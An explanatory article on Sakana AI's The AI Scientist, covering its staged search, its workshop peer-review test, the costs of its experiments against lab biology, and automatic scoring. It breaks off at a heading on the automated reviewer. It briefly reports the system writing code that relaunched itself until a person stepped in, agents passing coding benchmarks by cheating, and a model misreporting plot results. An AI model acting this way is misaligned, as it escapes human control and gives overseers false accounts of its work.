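The search has four stages. At the end of each, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next.

| Stage | Purpose | When it ends | Nodes in the workshop runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a basic version working | The code runs successfully | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust the training settings | Training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 |
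| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Find out which components matter | The budget runs out | 12 |

A project has 57 nodes, including failed ones, whereas the 2024 version allowed five experiments with four repair attempts each. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random starting values so that the system can report the average result and how much the results vary.

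Yamada and colleagues show part of a real search, on how to stop networks relying on shortcuts such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. The system began by building a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue, and tested whether slowing down part of the learning would help. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, added photographs of faces and birds, and corrected an uneven split between the training and test data. In the final stage, it varied parts of the method, such as the length of a warm-up period.

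People still shape this version through its prompts, which list ten example datasets the system can download, recommend a software library and limit each experiment to one hour. But a language model now chooses the measures of success, right after it settles on an idea. With a template, a researcher had at least confirmed that the score suited the subject.

### The workshop test

In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the second version of the system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomed studies of methods that had failed. The organisers and the conference leadership agreed to the test, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not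 which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated work should appear alongside human work. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the withdrawal came before the final review, so the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper. They told the team they would very probably have accepted it.

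Sakana AI's announcement says that people only supplied the broad topic and picked the three papers. The supplement by Yamada and colleagues shows that they also made choices along the way, keeping one idea, one experiment and one draft for each paper:

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experimental attempts | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
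| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The researchers looked for ideas that suited the workshop and that the system seemed able to carry out, code that ran properly and tested the stated hypothesis, and drafts without missing figures or broken citations. For the pest detection paper, they also found the data themselves and steered the prompt towards practical subjects such as agriculture.

The team argues that without this filtering the same three papers would still have appeared, but among many others and at a higher total cost. This is a good defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers, since nobody edited them. It is a weaker defence of full automation, because people chose which of 161 ideas deserved more work, and that choice is part of research.

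The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a network that has learned to add and multiply should be able to handle an expression it has never seen. The system trained a network that reads arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and represents each symbol as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To try to help the network generalise, the system added a penalty for large differences between successive embeddings. The penalty didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse.

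The team's own review found that the system had generated its training and test examples at random without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This is a serious problem in a study of generalisation, because a network can answer those examples from memory. The overlap could also have hidden a real benefit from the penalty. Neither of the two workshop reviews that Yamada and colleagues reproduce mentions the overlap.

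The paper was also unclear about where the penalty applied. The team worried that readers would think the penalty acted on the network's hidden states, which serve as its running memory, and one workshop reviewer did describe it that way. Sakana AI also says that the system credited a 2016 book for a standard type of network that dates from 1997.

The test shows that the system could write a paper that reviewers took seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that the science was sound. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions but only one of the system's three, even though people had selected its best work to submit. The team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

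Two other companies' systems, Carl and Zochi, also had papers in human peer review around this time. According to Yamada and colleagues, people wrote part of Carl's papers and guided Zochi's experiments, so The AI Scientist has the better claim to have produced a complete paper. *Nature* published the team's account of both versions on 25 March 2026.

### The stated reason for choosing machine learning

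The researchers chose machine learning because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer. But *The AI Scientist* says the method could extend to almost any discipline, including biology and physics, "given an adequate way of automatically executing experiments". It mentions cloud laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order remotely. Yamada and colleagues suggest that people could also run the experiments and return the data. In 2026, UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* still said the system could do research only in computer science.

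Much of the system would carry over to other subjects, including the archive of ideas, the literature search and the write-up. But an "adequate way" to run experiments has to include more than a machine that follows instructions. Each template also came with materials, a working procedure, a baseline and a measurement that software could read. King's group had to assemble the equivalent for yeast before Adam could test anything. The second version of The AI Scientist could do without a template largely because its materials were datasets and software that it could download. A version for yeast would still need someone to supply the strains.

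## How much cheaper and faster is a small machine learning experiment than a laboratory one?

Each idea that The AI Scientist tried in 2024 cost between $5 and $15, and no experiment could run for more than two hours. An ordinary biology experiment costs hundreds or thousands of dollars and takes days or weeks. Only small machine learning experiments have this advantage, because a large training run costs more than many laboratory experiments.

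### What a 2024 paper cost

A 12-hour run on eight H100 chips uses 96 chip-hours, or about two chip-hours for each of the roughly 50 ideas, including those that never became papers.

The researchers also paid for the language models. On the diffusion template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 38 papers for about $250, or $7 each, while GPT-4o produced 16 for about $300, or $19 each. Over all three templates, the two models wrote 128 papers for about $1,650, or $13 each, in line with the researchers' estimate of $10 to $15. The cheapest model, DeepSeek Coder, wrote 90 papers for about $30 in total, but they often lacked sections or results.

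These totals seem to leave out the cost of the chips. *The AI Scientist* says that model fees made up most of the cost and calls the computing cost of the experiments "negligible". It would not be negligible for someone who had to rent the same machine. Amazon Web Services charged $5.19 an hour for an H100 chip in the United States in mid-2026, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. At that price, 96 chip-hours would cost $498, twice what the researchers paid for Claude.

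The experiments did not need such powerful chips, though. The researchers left much of the H100s' capacity unused and thought cheaper chips would have taken about as long. Rental prices have also risen, from $1.70 an hour for a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures cited by Akash Network, a company that sells computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the increase to a surge in demand for AI models.

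| Chip and rental terms | Price per chip-hour | 96 chip-hours | Claude fees plus chips, per diffusion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (older chip), AWS, mid-2026 | $1.48 | $142 | $10 |
| H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $163 | $11 |
| H100, AWS, March 2025 | $3.93 | $378 | $17 |
| H100, AWS, mid-2026 | $5.19 | $498 | $20 |

Even with the most expensive chips, a paper cost only about $20. The estimate leaves out a larger expense, which is the human work of building the system, preparing its templates, and checking the code before trusting a result. An hour of a researcher's time could easily cost more than $20.

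### Three ordinary biology experiments

Laboratories that work for other researchers publish their prices, which makes it possible to cost some common experiments.

**Testing compounds on cells.** To test whether a compound kills cancer cells, a technician grows the cells in a plastic plate with 96 or 384 small wells and adds the compound. A dye then produces light that shows how many cells are still alive. Reaction Biology's *Cell Proliferation and Viability Assays* specifies 72 hours between adding the compound and measuring the result in the standard version of this test.

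CeMM, a research institute in Vienna, lists a basic 384-well plate at €44 in *Screening Prices 2025*, but each batch costs another €769, and adapting an existing test to a new project costs €800. The first plate therefore costs €1,613, and another plate in a later batch costs €813. Developing a new test costs €6,400. Ohio State's *Cost structure* also lists a set-up fee, typically $7,500, and then $1 per well.

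**RNA sequencing** measures which genes are active in a sample. A small experiment might compare three treated cultures with three untreated ones. Emory's *Pricing Overview* lists sequencing at $320 per sample for small projects and RNA extraction at $24, so the six samples cost $2,064.

Waiting times vary widely. USC Norris' *RNAseq Submission Process* (2026) gives a wait of 10 working days for fewer than 30 samples if the customer supplies RNA that passes a quality check. UNC Lineberger's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* reports an average of 6.3 working weeks, including extraction, but that average includes projects with thousands of samples, so small projects are probably faster.

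Customers can pay to shorten part of the wait. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *RNA Sequencing* lists one method of preparing a sample, for the university's own researchers, at $61 in 11 to 16 working days or $161 in four or five. Sequencing the sample adds to both the time and the cost.

Adam's experiments needed yeast strains that each lacked one gene. *Protocol for marker-free genome editing in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (Hemani, Grissom and Chi, 2025) describes how to make one. Researchers build a piece of DNA that contains a marker gene and has ends matching the DNA on either side of the gene they want to delete. Some of the yeast cells swap the target gene for the marker, which lets them grow on a plate where the other cells can't.

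Copying the DNA takes two or three hours, but the cells need three or four days to grow into colonies. With a day or two of preparation, the deletion takes four to six days. Removing the marker so researchers can reuse it takes another three or four days.

The materials can be cheap. *DNA-BOT*, which describes a robotic method for assembling DNA, reports that consumables cost $1.50 to $5.50 per construct. Most of the cost of making a strain in-house is probably the researcher's time. Ordering one is slower, since Synbio Technologies' *Microbial Gene Editing* lists delivery times starting at four weeks. The quickest option is to take a strain from an existing collection, as King's group did.

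Money can shorten a queue, but it has less effect on how fast cells grow. McCarty points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under ideal conditions, but human cells only about once a day.

### Cycles per month and attempts per budget

Waiting time matters most when researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next. The table below shows how many experiments fit into 30 days when run this way, and how many attempts a budget of 10,000 would buy (in euros for the cell test and dollars for the rest).

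| Experiment | Length of one cycle | Cycles in 30 days | Attempts for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small machine learning experiment | 2 hours | 360 | 663 ideas |
| Cell test, one plate | 5 days | 6 | 11 |
| RNA sequencing, six samples | 10 working days or more | 2 at most | 4 |
| Yeast gene deletion | 4 to 6 days | 5 to 7 | Depends mainly on wages |

The machine learning row deliberately uses a high estimate for time, The AI Scientist's two-hour limit, although one of the system's templates could train a small language model on Shakespeare in a few minutes. The budget covers 13 complete runs on the diffusion template, including Claude's fees and the most expensive chips in the earlier table. Each idea could include up to five experiments. The time for the cell test includes one day to prepare the cells and another to measure them and plan the next round. The RNA figure excludes the time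 needed to grow the cells.

On these assumptions, machine learning allows 50 to 180 times as many cycles as the laboratory experiments in the same time, and 60 to 165 times as many attempts for the same money. The cost comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because laboratory prices usually include technicians' work, while the machine learning figure includes no wages.

Biology experiments cost less per test when researchers can run many at once. A well on CeMM's basic plate costs about 11 cents before the batch fee, less than the price of training even a small network. Emory charges $2,800 for a sequencing run that reads 1.6 billion fragments of DNA and $14,900 for one that reads 26 billion, so the larger run costs about a third as much per fragment.

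But all the wells on a plate normally go through the same procedure. A laboratory can test thousands of compounds in a week if it runs the same test on each. A different question may need another test, with another set-up fee of €800 or €6,400 and more time to get it working. The AI Scientist could try 50 different changes to its code in one run without any new set-up, because people had done that work once, when they prepared the template.

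This flexibility suits a system whose main strength is producing varied ideas. Adam had only one type of hypothesis, so it could make good use of plates and a fixed procedure.

### Why cheap failure matters

The AI Scientist often failed to get its experiments working. When it used GPT-4o on the diffusion template, for example, it completed experiments for only 17 of its 51 ideas.

If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the average cost of one success is

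$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A system that succeeds a third of the time needs three attempts per success on average, which cost $45 at $15 per idea. If each attempt were a six-sample RNA experiment, a success would cost about $6,200 and take at least six weeks. Raising the success rate to 90% would save about $28 per success for the machine learning system and $3,900 for the laboratory one. The builders of a machine learning system could therefore release one that failed most of the time and still get plenty of results from it, while a laboratory system with the same failure rate would be hard to afford.

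Because each attempt costs little, an AI system can also fix failed code and run it again. When code crashes, the computer normally returns an error message at once, so the system can start on a repair. Biologists often have to plan for failure before they start. *A user-friendly and streamlined protocol for CRISPR/Cas9 genome editing in budding yeast* (Novarina, Koutsoumpa and Milias-Argeitis, 2022) advises researchers to prepare at least two guide RNAs, the molecules that direct a DNA-cutting enzyme to its target. Software can predict which guide RNAs are likely to work, but researchers can't be sure until they try them in living yeast.

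Some laboratory failures are also hard to explain. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After six months of investigation, the team found that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction, which nothing in the experimental plan would have revealed.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that autonomous research gets harder as it takes more time and money to find out that an idea is wrong. Checking a proof takes seconds, but calculating whether a new material would be stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and researchers must then interpret the result. On this range, small machine learning experiments are close to proof checking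 in speed, but their results are much less conclusive.

Cheap experiments that fail are useful only if somebody notices the failure. A crash is obvious, but a language model that gets an excellent score because it has seen the answers looks like a success. Running more experiments with the same mistake then produces more wrong results.

### Larger training runs

The AI Scientist's templates used very small experiments. The researchers say they did this to save computing power, and that the method could handle larger experiments. They expected computing to make up a bigger share of the cost of those.

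AWS's price list gives an example of the next step up, in which a customer reserves four machines, each with eight H100s, for 48 hours. This cost $6,041 at March 2025 prices and would cost $7,973 at mid-2026 prices. A careful researcher comparing a new method with a standard one might do three runs of each to allow for chance, which would cost about $48,000 at the mid-2026 prices.

That is 23 times the price of the six-sample RNA experiment. Each run also takes two days, so a month allows 15 cycles instead of 360. At this scale machine learning is still faster than most laboratory work, but it's no longer cheap, and a system that wastes two attempts out of three would be expensive to run.

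Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, costs far more. As a rough illustration, running 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days would use 21.6 million chip-hours, or 225,000 times as many as one of The AI Scientist's runs. This would cost about $51 million at the March 2026 contract price and $112 million at AWS's mid-2026 price. The same number of chip-hours on B300s, a newer and faster chip, would cost about $303 million. A company that owns its chips would pay a different amount, and all these figures leave out staff, data and earlier test runs. Trying 50 ideas this way to see which ones worked would be prohibitively expensive, at more than $2.5 billion even at the lowest of these prices.

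### What small experiments can show about large models

A cheap experiment is useful only if its result matters. Some phenomena, such as grokking, happen in small networks that train quickly, so researchers can study them directly at low cost. A small experiment can also disprove a general claim, such as that a method always speeds up training, because one well-run counterexample is enough.

It is much harder to show that an improvement will carry over to a large model. Researchers often describe how a model's error falls with its size, $N$, using a power law. Suppose that a standard method and a new one have these errors:

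$$L_{\text{standard}}(N) = 8N^{-0.10}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(N) = 6N^{-0.08}$$

In this invented example, a network with 100,000 adjustable numbers has an error of 2.53 with the standard method and 2.39 with the new one, so the new method looks about 6% better. The two methods have equal error at around 1.8 million adjustable numbers. At a billion, the errors are 1.01 and 1.14, so the new method is about 14% worse. Repeating the small experiment would measure the new method's advantage at that size more precisely, but it would not show that the advantage reverses in larger networks.

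Researchers can reduce this risk by training networks of several sizes and checking whether the benefit shrinks with size. Each larger network costs more, and the trend might still change beyond the largest one they can afford. Small experiments are therefore most useful for finding mistakes and choosing which ideas are worth a more expensive test, though researchers may reject an idea that works only in large models.

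The AI Scientist often failed to make fair comparisons even at small scale, partly because the researchers allowed it so few experiments. On the diffusion template, doubling the chip time for every idea to allow more experiments would have added only about $13 to the cost of a paper, at mid-2026 H100 prices.

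## Why does it help that machine learning experiments are written as code?

In a small machine learning experiment, the plan, the equipment, the procedure and the results can all be text files, so a language model can do most of the work by reading and editing them. When the code crashes, the error message is text too. Laboratory experiments can't yet be done entirely through text, although several groups are trying to make that possible.

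### An experiment made of text

The table compares a small machine learning experiment with a test of whether a compound kills cancer cells.

| Part of the experiment | Machine learning | Cell test |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A list of changes to a script | A written protocol that a person interprets |
| Equipment | Code that defines the network, plus software libraries | Plates, pipettes, an incubator and a plate reader |
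| Material | A file of data | Living cells, the compound and a dye |
| Procedure | A command that runs the script | Several days of handling and waiting |
| Record | Files and logs that the script saves | Instrument readings and whatever notes people made |

The AI Scientist could add a second branch to a diffusion model by editing code, whereas a biologist who wants a different instrument has to buy or build one. The computer is also a physical object, but software hides most of its details. The AI Scientist could therefore run its experiments without identifying the hardware correctly, and one of its papers named the wrong graphics chip.

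Code is also easy to copy and restore. If an edit makes things worse, the system can go back to the old file and loses only the time spent running the experiment. The second version of The AI Scientist depends on this when it returns to an earlier attempt and tries something else. A biologist can't undo adding a compound to a plate of cells, so trying a different step means starting again with new cells.

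### One failed run

The system uses error messages to repair its code. In the grokking template, for example, the script tries to save its results in a folder that doesn't exist. Python stops the script and prints an error message, which normally gives the missing path and the line of code that tried to use it. Aider receives the message and edits the script, for example by adding a line that creates the folder, and the system runs the same command again.

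Nobody has to look at the machine, because the evidence and the repair are both text. Aider's four repair attempts can make up for a lot of bad code. Suppose that each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts works is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.67$$

Attempts aren't independent. A model may repeat its mistake, which lowers the chance that the next attempt succeeds, but each error message gives it more information, which raises that chance.

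Letting the system edit anything can cause problems. *The AI Scientist* reports that in one run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in.

### A failed run in the laboratory

Faults are harder to find when an experiment involves liquids, even without any biology. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) connected language-model agents to a liquid-handling robot at Google and had them work with food colouring and water. In one experiment, the robot was supposed to halve the concentration of four dyes at each of 11 steps, but for three of the dyes it divided the concentration by only about 1.4 to 1.5. This error builds up over the steps, since 11 perfect halvings make a dye 2,048 times weaker, while dividing by 1.45 at each step makes it only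 about 60 times weaker.

The agent saw from the measurements that something was wrong and suggested that the robot hadn't mixed the liquid enough. A human operator then watched side-view video of the wells and found two faults. The robot was releasing and collecting liquid at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye settled, so it carried forward nearly 70% of the dye instead of half. Some of the pipette tips also touched the bottom, which partly blocked them. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and changed the mixing, and the average dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. The agent's first explanation was partly right, but the measurements contained no information about where the tips were.

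In another experiment, the agent worked out the cause of an apparent fault itself. The robot had eight pipette channels, and channel 8 seemed to deliver 28 to 47% less dye than it should. The agent had earlier mixed the dye with only seven channels, because eight tips did not quite fit in the trough. Dye had stuck to the inside of those seven tips and later washed out, adding about 41% to what they delivered. Channel 8 had stayed dry and was the only accurate one. To confirm this, the agent repeated the mixing but kept channel 1 dry instead, and the apparent fault moved to channel 1.

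An agent can debug physical equipment, but it may have to design and run further experiments to learn what it could have read at once in an error message.

A cell test has even more possible causes of failure. If a compound doesn't kill any cancer cells, the hypothesis may be wrong, but the compound may also have broken down in storage, the technician may have added too little, or the plate reader may be faulty. Researchers therefore include controls, such as wells with a drug that reliably kills these cells. If those cells survive too, something is wrong with the test, but the control doesn't show what, and each repeat takes another three days.

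In machine learning, too, when a new method fails to improve a score, the idea may be bad, or the code may contain a bug that doesn't stop it running. But the researcher can change one line and rerun the experiment on the same data, which is much easier than repeating an experiment on cells with everything else unchanged.

### How good the coding had to be

Writing experiments as code helps only if the system can program. *The AI Scientist* credits the reliability of the coding assistant Aider, which had solved 18.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench, with making full automation possible for the first time. SWE-bench measures whether a program can fix real problems that users reported in public software projects, and checks each fix by running tests.

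The templates were probably easier to work on than the tasks behind the 18.9% score, which sounds too low to support that claim. They were small, self-contained files, and Aider could try again after an error. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished the experiments for only 83 of its 154 ideas.

Coding agents have improved a lot since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports a top score of 97% in September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) dates that set to August 2024, so Aider's score comes from an earlier version of the benchmark and isn't directly comparable.

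The 97% may also overstate the models' ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the tasks in training. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of some tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on Verified but 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor.

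OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the best pass rate on the harder test had also risen quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Researchers then found that agents could pass some tasks by cheating. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a repaired version of the test, which the leading models have also nearly mastered.

A system with a current coding agent should therefore lose far fewer ideas to failed experiments than The AI Scientist did in 2024.

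### What the field had already put online

The AI Scientist also started with a great deal of other people's work. Its language template came from NanoGPT, a popular program for training small language models, and its diffusion template came from the tiny-diffusion project. The grokking template drew on two public reimplementations of an earlier study. The training texts, software libraries and database of papers were also online.

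Ten months before the system appeared, the statistician Donoho (2023) described in *Data Science at the Singularity* how much this kind of sharing, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility", could speed up research. In a field that has it, researchers publish their data along with code that others can rerun exactly, and they compete on shared tasks with an agreed score and a public leaderboard.

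Donoho argues that progress is slower if any of these is missing. The Netflix Challenge, a contest to predict film ratings, had public data and a score, but the teams didn't generally share their code, so others couldn't build on it. Many clinical studies can't release their patients' data. Machine learning had come closest to having everything, through services such as GitHub for code, Hugging Face for datasets and pretrained models, and Kaggle for competitions. (A pretrained model is a network that someone has already trained, which saves others the expense of starting from nothing.)

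As a result, a researcher could rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. Often a script could fetch the code and data, modify the experiment and run it without human help. The AI Scientist does something close to this once it has an idea.

Donoho may give sharing too much credit for the rapid progress of AI. He suggests that other methods could have improved as much as deep learning did with the same investment, which is impossible to check. His account better explains why the field was ready for automation, because if a stranger can repeat an experiment with one line of code, a program can too. *AutoResearch AI* similarly attributes the faster automation of computational fields to work that machines can easily read, replay and check.

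Biologists also share a lot of data and programs. Donoho mentions public gene sequences, free analysis software and a protein-structure contest that began about 30 years ago. An AI system can download the yeast genome, but someone still has to supply the yeast for a lab experiment.

Public code also helped because language models learn to program from it. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that few examples exist of the software that controls laboratory instruments, and that manufacturers use inconsistent commands. One centrifuge may take its speed in revolutions per minute, while another takes the force on the sample. A model that can operate one laboratory may therefore fail in the next, even if the experiment is the same.

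### Turning laboratory work into code

Researchers have written laboratory procedures in machine-readable form for years. *PRISM* (2026) describes XDL, a language for automated chemistry, and Autoprotocol, which covers general actions such as pipetting and incubating. The paper also notes that such descriptions help little in checking whether a procedure is physically possible.

Autoprotocol was meant for cloud laboratories. One of these, Emerald Cloud Lab, accepts experiments through a website or as computer commands. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) consider commercial cloud laboratories a credible way to run experiments through code, but they conclude that systems have completed the whole research loop without people only in purely computational work.

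Someone has to connect each instrument to the software. The A-Lab in Berkeley has 28 devices of 16 types, and *LAP* (2026) reports that each runs through a custom-written adapter. If each of $n$ agents needs its own link to each of $m$ instruments, people have to write $n \times m$ links. A common standard would reduce this to $n+m$, so five agents and 16 instruments would need 21 links instead of 80.

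**Experiment-as-Code Labs.** Yang and colleagues want scientists and agents to describe an experiment without programming each device. In their battery laboratory at the University of Michigan, the old software controlled a pump by sending it raw bytes. The new version is a short line of text:

`pump_2.dispense: {flow_rate: 4, volume: 0.7}`

A program called a compiler turns a list of such lines into device commands in the right order. The system also tracks the laboratory's state and checks each step against it. For instance, it allows a request to heat something to 80°C only if the heater is free and can safely reach that temperature.

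The team tested the system on a real experiment, measuring how well lithium sulfate solutions of six concentrations conduct electricity. Conductivity was highest at 2.15 moles per kilogram, and the results agreed with earlier research. The old software always measured density and viscosity too, but the new description left these steps out, which saved time and materials.

This shows that the software can coordinate real instruments. It is weaker evidence that the same description would work in other laboratories, or that an AI agent could use it to discover something. The researchers specified the experiment themselves and chose a laboratory that was unusually easy to control by computer.

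Code doesn't remove the physical difficulties, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The system can't recover chemicals it has used. Instructions may be ambiguous. The time in "incubate for 24 hours" could be counted from the command or from when the temperature settles, which may be hours later. And if an incubator's sensor has drifted, it can report the right temperature while the cells sit at the wrong one, and the program will finish without an error.

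*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with the protocols scientists write for each other. The system first checks a protocol for mistakes, such as a missing step or a vague instruction to add "an appropriate amount of buffer". It then rewrites the protocol using 26 types of standard action. For example, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are in use. Finally, the system groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 supported devices, or to a person if no device can do the job.

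The researchers tested the mistake-finding stage on 259 faulty protocols from student teams in a biology competition. Using notes from earlier practice on other protocols, the system identified the type of error 76.8% of the time. Its repairs averaged 55.5 out of 100.

They tested the translation into code separately:

- The system chose the same device or person as the experts for 74.7% of the groups of actions.
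- Among the groups that a machine should handle, 63.3% produced code that passed the available device checks.
- Two language models judged how faithfully the code carried out the intended experiment, and gave it 53.8 out of 100.

These results were 7 to 13 points better than those of the best general-purpose model in the comparison, but they are too low for a laboratory to run the code unsupervised. None of the tests involved carrying out the experiments.

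*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) reports a much higher first-attempt success rate, 97%, for an agent that writes protocols from ordinary language, but the tests were in simulated laboratories. A simulator can catch only the problems its builders thought to include. In the Google laboratory, the simulator rejected the plan to lower eight tips into a trough too narrow for them, but it did not predict that dye would stick to the seven tips the agent used instead.

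Some of this practical knowledge can be written down afterwards. Delley and colleagues gave agents the puzzle of identifying mixtures of dyes from camera images. One agent recorded lessons about the equipment, such as which small volumes the robot transferred unreliably. A second agent received these notes, and its final error on a similar puzzle was less than a fifth of the first agent's. But the notes alone were not enough. When agents had to plan the whole experiment in advance, the one with notes did slightly worse than the one before it.

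### When the code runs but the idea is wrong

Li and colleagues warn that a system can produce "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment". The AI Scientist also had the opposite problem, where the idea was reasonable but the code did something else. One of its papers proposed teaching a language model different writing styles, but the code seems to have assigned the style labels at random at every training step. In other cases, the system changed how it calculated a score but compared the result with a baseline that used the old calculation. This code didn't crash, so Aider had no error message to respond to.

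The number of completed experiments is a poor guide to the quality of the papers. DeepSeek Coder finished the experiments for 93 ideas, ten more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers found Claude's papers consistently better.

This is a strong reason to check the papers before trusting them. It is a weaker objection to the idea that code made machine learning easier to automate, because code also makes mistakes easier to find afterwards. The researchers stored copies of the files from each experiment, so anyone who doubts a result can read exactly what the system did and run it again. The Google team, by contrast, could diagnose its first dilution problem only because cameras had filmed the wells.

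Still, someone has to know what to look for. The system's automated reviewer flagged the faulty branch in the dual-scale denoising paper as needing more detail but missed the mistake.

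## What can an automatic score judge, and what does it miss?

A program can usually measure whether one version of a machine learning experiment scored better than another. It is much worse at judging whether a whole paper is sound, new or worth reading. The AI Scientist scores both experiments and papers. It calculates metrics such as test loss (a model's error on data not used in training) from the experiment's results, and it gets review scores from a language model that reads the finished paper as a conference reviewer would.

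Even a correct metric can mislead if the system misreads it. Yamada and colleagues reproduce the records of one project on networks that rely on shortcuts. The system compared ordinary training with three variants of a new method, and calculated each network's accuracy on its worst group of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, ordinary training scored 80.9%, while a variant called Multi-Scale scored 71.1%, the lowest of the four. But the language model that inspected the plots wrote that Multi-Scale did slightly better than the other methods, and said in its summary that Multi-Scale reduced the reliance on shortcuts. Its notes on another plot mentioned a possible drop in performance. On the other two datasets, all four methods scored 100%, so the metric could not rank them.

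### What makes a metric useful

Checking a finished sudoku is much quicker than solving one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do the task. He lists five properties that make a task easy to check. The table applies them to a small machine learning benchmark and to a test of whether a compound kills cancer cells.

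| Property | Machine learning benchmark | Cell test |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as better | Yes, a lower error | Yes, fewer living cancer cells |
| Each check is fast | Minutes to two hours, including training | At least three days |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough chips | Yes, up to 384 wells on a plate |
| The score closely tracks quality | Depends on the data and the number of runs | Depends on the cells, the handling and the number of repeats |
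| The score has degrees, not just pass or fail | Yes | Yes |

The cell test does well on most of this list. A plate reader produces a number without human judgement, and the robots Adam and Eve both worked from measurements of this kind, so automatic scores also exist outside machine learning. The big difference is how long each score takes to produce.

Karpathy, who wrote NanoGPT, describes a verifiable task as one that an AI can "practice". He says the AI must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and get a reward for success (quoted in Willison, 2025). A cell test provides the reward, but each attempt uses up cells and takes days.

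Wei and Karpathy mainly discuss training, in which each score changes the model. The AI Scientist uses scores to choose what to try next, without retraining its language model, but this also requires many quick, informative results.

People can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. In Wei's example, reading someone's solution to a programming problem is tedious, but a good set of tests can check it at once. Researchers had done this work for The AI Scientist's machine learning templates by writing the code that calculates the score. Some laboratories charge for the same kind of preparation when they develop a new cell test.

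A search program also needs a score that is hard to cheat, which Wei's fourth property only partly covers. A program that tries many options may find one that raises the score without improving anything, as happened with the ideas that accidentally let a language model see the text it was supposed to predict.

The limits of an automatic score matter less when the score is the goal. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions by guessing and checking. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Finding a smaller one counts as success, even if the solution is useless for any other problem. A machine learning researcher usually wants a method that works on new data and in other models, and a better score on one benchmark is only partial evidence of that.

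### When the best score is luck

The starting values of a network are usually random, so training it twice can produce two different scores. Suppose a system tries $n$ changes that have no effect, and chance alone moves each score by a random amount $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average size of the best result has an upper limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

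For 50 changes, the limit is $2.8\sigma$ and the average is about $2.25\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 1%, the best of 50 worthless changes will, on average, look about 2.25% better than an accurately measured baseline. If a paper reports that change and leaves out the other 49, readers can't see the evidence that the improvement came from luck.

Repeating the experiment helps. Averaging five runs of every idea would reduce the apparent gain to about 1%, and a fresh run of the winner would show no gain on average. Small machine learning experiments take little time and computing power, so they can be repeated this way, and the second version of The AI Scientist repeats some of its runs. In a cell test, repeats can share a plate, but confirming the result with a new batch of cells takes at least another three days.

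Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the test is faulty. Rerunning the successful workshop paper's experiment would have produced much the same misleading score, because the test data would still have overlapped with the training data.

### How the automated reviewer works

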